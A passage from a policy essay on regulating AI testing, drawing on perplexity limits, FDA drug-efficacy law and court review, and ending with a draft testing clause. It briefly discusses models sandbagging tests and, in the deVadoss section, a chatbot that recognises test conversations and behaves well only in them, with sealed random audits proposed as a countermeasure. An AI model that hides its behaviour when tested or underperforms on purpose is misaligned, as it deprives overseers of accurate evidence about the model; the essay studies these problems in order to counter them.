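Developers might also find ways to make a model's perplexity look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns a probability of zero to every token containing that letter, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity is infinite too. It could be very capable and still comply with any limit. An auditor would catch such an obvious trick but might struggle with a subtler one, such as an unusual way of dividing text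 into tokens. Evaluators worry about models that deliberately do badly on tests, and this kind of limit would give developers the same incentive.

Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, because it would slow development and companies could amend it later. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much it might slow development. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the best models gained 16 points a year on a capability index, models under a limit would gain about eight. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies, especially if a limit led them to focus entirely on other methods.

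The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and had already acknowledged that perplexity does not measure progress outside pretraining. Kaplan supports sharing loss figures and using common measures. Faisal reports that Kaplan would use a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would have auditors inside the companies check these measures.

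Kaplan's evidence is enough to reject perplexity as the only limit, but it does not show that a capability index would last longer in a law. An index depends on its benchmarks, which go out of date quickly, and Anthropic used an internal version that outsiders would have trouble reproducing. A legislator who wrote "149 points" into a statute could find within a year or two that the companies calculated those points differently.

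Neither proposal is a law, and OpenAI's leaves the main decisions open: where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal is therefore not ready to copy into a statute, but for the same reason nobody has yet built a compliance department around it.

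A limit on perplexity would also become riskier to remove the longer it lasted. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods they were not allowed to use fully. If officials lifted the limit after three years, companies could apply all those discoveries at once. Officials who feared a sudden jump in AI capability might keep a limit they no longer believed in.

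### The case for acting before the test is ready

Given these concerns, a regulator might decide to wait until evaluators agree. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

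The harm done by waiting for more evidence is easy to overlook when developers control that evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, and that AI companies could do the same. They propose that governments begin with rules requiring companies to produce information.

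SB 53 partly follows this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to ease the dilemma, because companies have to disclose how they manage risks and the government can use what it learns to write better rules. A disclosure rule also does less damage if it becomes outdated, since a company that has to publish its test results can also publish results from newer tests.

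The workplace limits support early action more than their reputation suggests. If OSHA had used its ordinary procedure from the start, it would probably have had limits for a few dozen substances in 2014 instead of several hundred. For many chemicals, the alternative to a limit from 1968 was no limit. Workers exposed to n-hexane would have been better off with the newer limit, but even the old one let an inspector act against an employer who exposed them to 800 parts per million.

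Fixed rules have other advantages. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can reasonably ask to know which rules will apply. And because the EPA kept the same fuel-economy test, researchers can compare cars built 50 years apart. AI evaluators keep replacing their benchmarks, so they can rarely compare models even two years apart.

These arguments work best when the test is a minimum requirement. Suppose the first edition of the cyberattack test catches six in ten dangerous models in 2027 but only one in ten by 2031. If companies must also do other testing, the old edition still catches something and adds little burden beyond the time it takes to run. But if passing it protects companies from lawsuits, they may stop looking for the nine in ten it misses. The public could then be worse off than without the test, because a jury could otherwise have asked what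 a careful company would have done.

Early action also makes more sense where somebody can correct the rule quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports SB 53 as a first step but warns Congress not to copy it. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably amend the law when needed. Congress can take years to update a statute even when nearly everybody agrees on the change, as OSHA and the EPA have experienced.

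### How likely each kind of freezing is

The risks differ a good deal by route, and each has a warning sign that a rule-maker or judge can check without being an expert on AI.

| Route | Likelihood that an early AI test becomes fixed this way | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a statute | High, and already under way for computation thresholds | Only the legislature can change the number |
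| Company investment | High | Companies defend the old test mainly because of what they have spent on it |
| Safe harbour | Moderate | Passing the test ends the legal argument |
| Consent order | Moderate for standard wording, low for a particular test | The agency cites earlier settlements instead of evidence |
| Incorporation by reference | Low today, higher if agencies write detailed rules | The rule names one edition and nobody has to review it |
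| Presumption of conformity | Low until Europe has a standard for general-purpose models, then high | Companies stop running any test outside the standard |

The computation threshold is the clearest case because it is already in force, and other states have modelled their laws on California's. But it determines only which models the law covers, not how to test them. If it becomes outdated, the law will miss some dangerous models or burden some harmless ones, but evaluators will still be free to improve their methods.

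Incorporation by reference is unlikely for now because SB 53 and its counterparts do not require any particular test, but this could change quickly. On 18 November 2026 the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials writing mandatory standards will look for published documents to cite, and they may find only one on a given subject.

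Safe harbours appeal to legislators because they reward companies without punishing anyone. Their wording determines how strongly they fix a test. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects some companies that discover a violation through internal review while following the "most recent version" of NIST's guidance on generative AI. This doesn't tie the defence to one edition, but Texas still depends on NIST to keep the guidance up to date.

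The FTC's order against Workado refers to what the relevant fields accept rather than naming a particular test. If other orders copy that language, its meaning can change as evaluators change their minds. The greater danger is that a future order will name a benchmark because the company happened to be using it, and that lawyers will copy the name into later orders with the rest of the text.

Unlike the workplace limits, AI tests have some protection against staying in use too long. Models improve so fast that an old test may become useless within a year or two, and developers then want a new one. OpenAI replaced its single-prompt test of self-harm requests partly because recent models were scoring close to full marks. An exposure limit gives no such signal, because the meter measures exposure, not whether workers have nerve damage.

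Officials will notice that something has to change when every model scores 100% on a test of dangerous abilities. But they have little reason to ask whether a test of safe behaviour still measures anything when every model scores 100% on it, because that result looks like success.

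## Writing testing rules that can be revised

American drug law has stayed up to date better than the limits on chemicals in workplace air. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and described the kind of study they needed without naming particular tests. Officials have revised the details several times since, mostly without a new statute. People drafting AI testing rules can copy parts of this approach, but AI evaluation lacks some of the conditions that made it work.

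### Good studies instead of agreement

A 1938 law required companies to satisfy the FDA, the US drug regulator, that a new drug was safe, but not that it was effective. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), Judge Latchum of the federal court in Delaware described the Senate hearings that led to a requirement to show effectiveness too. One witness, the paediatrician Charles May, warned against trusting "a collection of impressions", which had let doctors believe in leeches for hundreds of years. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, then caused deformities in more than 10,000 babies in 46 countries, according to the FDA. The agency had kept the drug off the American market, but the disaster helped the wider reform pass.

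The 1962 amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. Congress defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug would have the effects claimed on its label. The Senate committee had considered allowing a claim only if most experts accepted it, but decided against this because it expected "a difference of responsible opinion" about many drugs. Experts had to agree on how to test a drug but not on whether it worked, so a minority view could prevail if good studies supported it, and a popular drug could fail if none did.

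The FDA had to apply the new standard to about 4,000 older drugs that were still on sale. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. The Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study* describes how 180 specialists in 30 panels judged each claim for each drug separately, using evidence from companies, FDA files and medical journals. They reviewed about 16,500 claims and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 drugs, about one in nine, were effective for every use their makers claimed. But the panels called only about 7% of the drugs ineffective and gave most of the others mixed verdicts such as "probably effective".

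In September 1969 the FDA published rules on what made a study adequate and well controlled. A court struck them down because the agency had not let the public comment first. The FDA proposed new rules in February 1970 and made them final less than 12 weeks later. The rules required a company to state the aim of its study, choose and group patients in ways that reduced bias, compare the drug with something else, and explain its analysis. The manufacturers' association told the FDA that there was "very little dispute" about such principles for new studies, but wanted an easier standard for drugs already on the market. Judge Latchum upheld the rules, partly because they left the details to researchers.

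The US Supreme Court approved the FDA's criteria in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). Nobody in the case disputed the science behind them. Hynson sold Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and related conditions. The company had defended the drug with a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter, and later sent more data. The FDA withdrew the drug's approval without a hearing. The Court held that the agency could refuse a hearing to a company whose evidence plainly failed the published criteria, but most of the justices thought Hynson had submitted enough to deserve one.

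### When experts generally recognise a drug as safe and effective

Drug law still relies partly on expert agreement. A company can sell a drug without approval if the drug has been in use for long enough and qualified experts generally recognise it as safe and effective. If the experts disagree, the company has to get approval first. Hynson argued that doctors' testimony and the existing literature showed that experts generally recognised Lutrexin as safe and effective. The Supreme Court ruled that expert agreement counts only if it rests on studies of the quality the FDA would require for approval.

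This is stricter than the *Frye* test, under which acceptance by the relevant experts is enough. Bite-mark evidence would have failed the stricter test because the dentists who agreed about it had no good studies.

If a law required approval for every AI model that evaluators did not generally recognise as safe, every frontier model would need approval. If the agency then demanded proof of safety, the law would amount to a ban. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for government approval of frontier models before release, but recommends a good deal of groundwork first. A general-recognition standard might work better for tests than for models. A developer could freely use a test if good studies had convinced evaluators that it measured what it was supposed to measure. To use a newer test, the developer would have to show the agency its evidence.

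### What AI evaluation lacks

| Condition that helped drug regulation | AI evaluation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts agreed on how to run a sound study | They agree on records and statistics, but not on how to infer real-world harm |
| The FDA required a standardised drug | Developers can keep a copy of a tested version, but they replace models within months |
| Most studies measured what happened to patients | Evaluators can observe bad advice, but not the catastrophes they are trying to prevent |
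| The FDA could keep a drug off the market | The California, New York and Illinois laws do not require approval before release |

When doctors disagreed about a drug, the FDA could examine what had happened to patients. During a dispute in the 1970s over amphetamines for weight loss, it reviewed 200 trials with 10,000 patients and concluded that the drugs worked, but that labels should recommend them only for short-term use. Evaluators could similarly review how chatbots handle conversations about self-harm, because people can read and mark the answers, but they have no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics.

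Drug researchers also found a way to stop patients' expectations from distorting a trial, by giving some of them a placebo. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a similar safeguard against evaluation awareness. Suppose a chatbot normally gives bad answers in 10% of conversations, but recognises 80% of test conversations and behaves perfectly in them. The test will show a failure rate of 2%. Under deVadoss's method, an auditor randomly chooses which future conversations with real users to examine, seals the list, and opens it after those conversations have taken place. The chatbot cannot behave better in the chosen conversations because nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

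deVadoss tried this only on artificial data. The auditor would also need access to private conversations, and would find problems only after release. That may be acceptable for bad medical advice but not for help with a pathogen.

### Method, result or process

A rule can prescribe a method, such as a particular benchmark. An inspector can easily check that a developer used the benchmark, but it will go out of date. A rule can instead prescribe a result, for example that a model must not substantially help a novice make a pathogen. Such a rule will still make sense in 20 years, but evaluators cannot reliably tell whether a model complies. A rule can also prescribe a process, for example that developers must write a plan before testing, follow it and let an outsider check the records. An auditor can verify all of this, but the planned test may still be useless.

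The FDA mostly regulates the process. Its *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) describes the features of a sound study and five acceptable kinds of comparison, such as with a placebo or no treatment. A company can ask for a waiver if it explains why a criterion does not fit, what it will do instead, and why the results will still be good evidence. Companies can therefore use a better method before the rules mention it, but only if officials are competent to judge the request.

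An AI rule could likewise require a plan, full records and a comparison for every test, and set numerical limits only for things evaluators know how to measure. This would give developers more direction than the EU AI Act's reference to the "state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act's wording leaves developers to define evaluation while its methods are still contested.

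### Who has to prove what

A drug company loses if the evidence about its drug is inconclusive, which is how 70% of the claims could fail even though the panels called so few drugs ineffective. If an AI agency had to prove that a model was dangerous, the developer could release it when the evidence was inconclusive, and the agency would have the most trouble stopping the developers that tested least.

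A drafter can divide the burden of proof between the developer and the agency. The developer could have to prove what tests can show, such as a success rate below 1% on certain tasks with a stated kind of elicitation. About 300 attempts without a success would be enough to show that. To block the release for any other reason, the agency would have to prove a serious danger that the tests had missed. This assigns testing to the party that has the model and the computers. But it leaves the public exposed to dangers that nobody can yet measure, so a legislature might reasonably put the whole burden on developers for a few abilities, such as help with pathogens.

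The drafter also has to deal with products already on sale. Congress gave the makers of older drugs two years to collect evidence, but many AI models would be obsolete before a two-year period ended.

### Who updates the rule

California's SB 53 leaves updates to the legislature, and its annual review covers the law's definitions but not testing methods, according to the text published by Public.Law. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the law too hard to update to serve as a federal model. It wants an agency that can change who is covered, what safety frameworks must contain and which incidents companies must report. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given a state agency some of this power by requiring it to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year.

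The criticism is fair about which models the law covers but weaker about testing, because SB 53 names no benchmark that could go out of date. However, the Department of Technology, which conducts the review, has no power to add a test once evaluators agree on one.

An agency can usually act faster than Congress, but it may still be too slow. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites research on how added procedures have slowed American rulemaking, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that AI will probably advance faster than the ordinary process. Court rules also take years, as with proposed Rule 707.

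Agencies can move faster by issuing guidance, which explains how they intend to apply the law but does not bind companies. For decades the FDA generally expected two good trials of a new drug, although since 1997 Congress had let it accept one with other supporting evidence. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), the agency's commissioner and a senior colleague announced that one trial would normally be enough. The FDA issued draft guidance in June without any change to the statute or regulations, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

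If a drug does not work, a single trial at the usual statistical threshold will wrongly suggest that it does about one time in 40. Two independent trials will both give that false result about one time in 1,600. Regulators who accept a single trial therefore have to rely heavily on the supporting evidence. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the single-trial policy. The advocacy group Public Citizen complained that Prasad and Makary cited no evidence for the surge in drug development they predicted. Officials who can tighten a standard quickly can also relax it just as quickly. A drafter can limit this risk by requiring officials to publish their reasons and take comments for a short period, perhaps 60 days, before changing the standard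 in either direction.

### Expiry dates

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a review, but a divided legislature may let a useful rule lapse. For AI, it would be safer to let the specific test expire but keep the duty to test. A benchmark could come off the agency's list after two years unless officials published reasons for keeping it. Developers would then have to use a different test.

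Test results also need expiry dates. deVadoss argues that a result should apply only to one fixed configuration of model, prompts, tools and memory, in stated circumstances and until a stated date. An agent that receives a new tool, for example, may no longer be the system that passed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) criticises Europe's first AI standards for assuming that a system's relevant properties are settled when it goes on sale. It predicts that the precedents these standards set will be hard to reverse in later revisions.

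Frequent retesting also gives bad systems more chances to pass by luck. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing each time, a developer who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one pass. deVadoss examines one solution, which is to allow a 2.5% chance of a lucky pass on the first attempt and halve it on each later attempt, so that the total stays below 5%. But the test eventually becomes so strict that acceptable systems usually fail too. Regulators could instead require developers to report every attempt, and treat a pass after 19 failures with suspicion.

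### Disclosing effort, failures and error

A rule can require developers to report every test they ran, how they elicited the model's abilities and the likely size of any error, even if evaluators disagree about which test is best. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers in 5% of test conversations, and its developer runs ten batches of 20 conversations. There is a 99% chance that at least one batch will contain no harmful answers, and if the developer could publish that batch alone, it could report a rate of zero.

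An average can also hide a problem that affects a small group. If teenagers account for 1% of conversations, a random sample would need about 30,000 conversations to include 300 of theirs. deVadoss recommends that regulators either budget for such testing or say plainly that a result is only an average. Testers can reduce the cost by simulating teenage users or sampling their conversations directly.

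Full disclosure could help attackers, so the agency might receive the details in confidence and publish a summary. The prompts and results are better evidence than measures of effort such as hours worked. A skilled tester may find more in a day than a weak team finds in a month, and a company that knows officials will look at hours may simply log more of them.

### Protecting honest reports

Liability already gives companies a reason not to look for danger, and these reports would give plaintiffs' lawyers more documents to use. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law. The exemption keeps journalists and competitors from getting the reports through records requests, but it does not by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy.

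A legislature could go further and prevent lawyers from using a report to prove fault. American aviation has similar protections. Pilots can report mistakes to a confidential NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use a report to punish the pilot unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Lawyers in a damages suit also cannot use the official investigators' conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence.

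A blanket protection for AI developers would deprive injured people of too much evidence. The Raine family's case relies partly on OpenAI's own scores from long conversations. A company could also try to shield any embarrassing document by attaching it to a report. A narrower clause could protect the report but not the underlying test records, and deny protection to a developer that hid results.

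Regulators can also discourage honesty by judging companies on their number of incidents, because a company that looks harder for failures will report more of them. deVadoss adds that if regulators count only the system's failures, switching it off will always look like an improvement, however bad the replacement is. If a hospital replaced an AI system with staff who made fewer mistakes but kept patients waiting for weeks, the incident count would fall.

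### How courts review an agency that is unsure

A developer that objects to a federal testing rule can ask a court to overturn it, but the judges will not expect the rule to rest on settled science. In the 1970s Congress passed several laws that let agencies act on findings "made at the very frontiers of scientific inquiry", as Davis puts it in *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law*.

The Supreme Court restricted this in the Benzene case of 1980. OSHA had cut the workplace limit for benzene, which can cause leukaemia, from ten parts per million of air to one. It had little evidence about exposures below ten, and assumed that no level was safe. The Court struck down the new limit. According to the leading opinion, OSHA first had to find that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable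 scientists supported them.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told officials who license power plants to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful. The Commission had made cautious estimates of other risks and disclosed the uncertainty about storage. The Court wrote that a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes this kind of scientific prediction within its expertise (quoted in Ballotpedia). *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler, 2021) describes deference as arguably at its peak when agencies address scientific matters.

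If the statute required a finding of serious danger, an agency that barred the release of models scoring above 20% on a cyberattack test would have to explain why such a score indicates that danger. The rule would probably hold up better in court if the agency admitted what the test could miss than if it presented the 20% limit as settled science.

Before *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. They must now use their own judgement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. If a federal statute covered "catastrophic risk" and an agency decided that this included suicides linked to chatbots, a judge would decide whether the agency was right. But courts still defer to agencies' reasonable findings of fact and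 policy choices, and Congress can still give an agency discretion, according to CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

A drafter should therefore write that the agency "shall list the tests it finds appropriate", rather than rely on a judge to read this power into a phrase such as "adequate testing". State courts review the actions of state agencies, such as New York's new AI office, under state law.

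### Asking researchers to form a consensus

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should help researchers work out what they agree on, following the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC authors discuss the evidence until they agree instead of voting. They describe remaining uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities and can record dissent. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

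NeurIPS could begin by creating a permanent working group and a special category for policy papers, and by holding debates accompanied by surveys. Bommasani suggests it could first address which evaluations are state of the art and how to set thresholds. Surveys would be especially useful to a court because neither the International AI Safety Report nor the Singapore Consensus is a poll.

Industry influence is a serious problem. Bommasani acknowledges that companies send many people to NeurIPS, are represented in its leadership and provide much of its funding, but believes that the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, while many people who know how to test leading models work for developers or depend on them for access. The conference could at least report company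 employees' answers separately, so that a regulator would know if, for example, 80% of employees considered a test adequate but only 40% of academics did.

Critics of the IPCC also say that its search for consensus favours expected outcomes over extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus report might contain little about the dangers that most need attention. A lawyer could then mistake the lack of coverage for evidence that those dangers are small.

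The drug panels may be a better model for choosing tests. They considered whether the evidence supported particular claims, and finished thousands of these narrow reviews in about three years. A panel of evaluators could judge whether good evidence supports using a particular test for a particular purpose, without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

### Two versions of a testing clause

Bommasani gives the example of a policy that requires safeguards for AI agents that score highly on CyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Someone drafting in a hurry might write a similar rule around the imaginary 500-task cyberattack test from the previous section:

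> Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must run the 2027 edition of the Cyberattack Test. The developer must not release a model that completes more than 20% of the tasks.

The clause is short, and an attorney general could enforce it with a single score. But it does not require serious elicitation or limit retesting. Suppose a model has a 21% chance of completing each task, independently of the others. It would pass about 31% of the time, and about two-thirds of the time if the developer could take the best of three attempts. The clause also keeps the 2027 edition in force after developers have learned to train for it. A revised version could read:

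> (1) Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must test whether the model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer must first record the tasks, elicitation methods and number of attempts it plans. (2) The developer must use at least one test from the agency's list. The agency must set a limit for each test and publish its reasons. A test leaves the list after 24 months unless the agency renews it after public comment. If the list is empty, an independent evaluator must approve the developer's choice of test and limit. (3) The developer must not release the model if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's score exceeds the limit. (4) The developer must send the agency every result, including those from abandoned runs, and describe the elicitation it used. (5) The agency may approve a different test and limit if the developer shows in advance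 that the test would provide evidence at least as good. (6) Nobody may use a report under part 4 to prove negligence unless the developer withheld results. Courts may still obtain the underlying records. Passing a test is not a defence.

An attorney general could still prove most violations with documents, such as the dated plan, the agency's list and the logs of each run. Because each test has its own limit, switching to a harder edition would not accidentally relax the rule. Developers would also have a reason to keep looking for danger, since passing would not protect them from a lawsuit.

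The revised clause also has weaknesses. With 500 tasks, a limit of 20% would in practice require a score of about 16% or less, which may surprise developers. The confidence interval does not account for prompts that nobody tried, so a developer with poor elicitation could still pass, although its report might reveal the problem. An evaluator who depends on the developer for work might approve a weak test. Without staff who understand the tests, the agency might renew old ones out of habit and approve whatever alternatives companies proposed.

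New officials could also raise every limit within a few months of an election. The legislature could prevent this by writing a maximum score into the statute, but then only the legislature could change that maximum.
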